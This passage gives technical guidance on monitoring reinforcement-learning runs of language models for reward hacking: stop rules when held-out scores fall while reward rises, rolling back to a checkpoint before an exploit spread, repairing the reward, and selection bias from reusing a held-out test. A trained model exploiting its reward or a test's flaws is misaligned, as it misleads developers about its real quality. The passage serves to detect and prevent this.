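The intervals between checks are a starting point, and a long or expensive run justifies more frequent ones. A sharp change in the format rate or the share of cut-off responses is reason to pause the run, since investigating the change takes minutes. The run should stop if a held-out measure falls by more than its normal variation at two evaluations in a row while the reward rises. One such fall is enough if the samples show an obvious exploit.

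After stopping a run, the team should roll back to a checkpoint from before the exploit began to spread. The checkpoint with the best held-out score may be too late, because a rare exploit can already be present when average quality peaks. The team should also repair the reward before continuing, since training with the same scorer will lead the policy back to the exploit. They can then score saved responses with the repaired reward to check that the exploit no longer raises it.

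The held-out test becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to make a choice. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. Using the same test to choose reward functions and training recipes adds to this selection bias, and over many runs the developer may select policies that exploit the test's flaws. A separate set of prompts, used once on the final checkpoint, gives an estimate without this bias.
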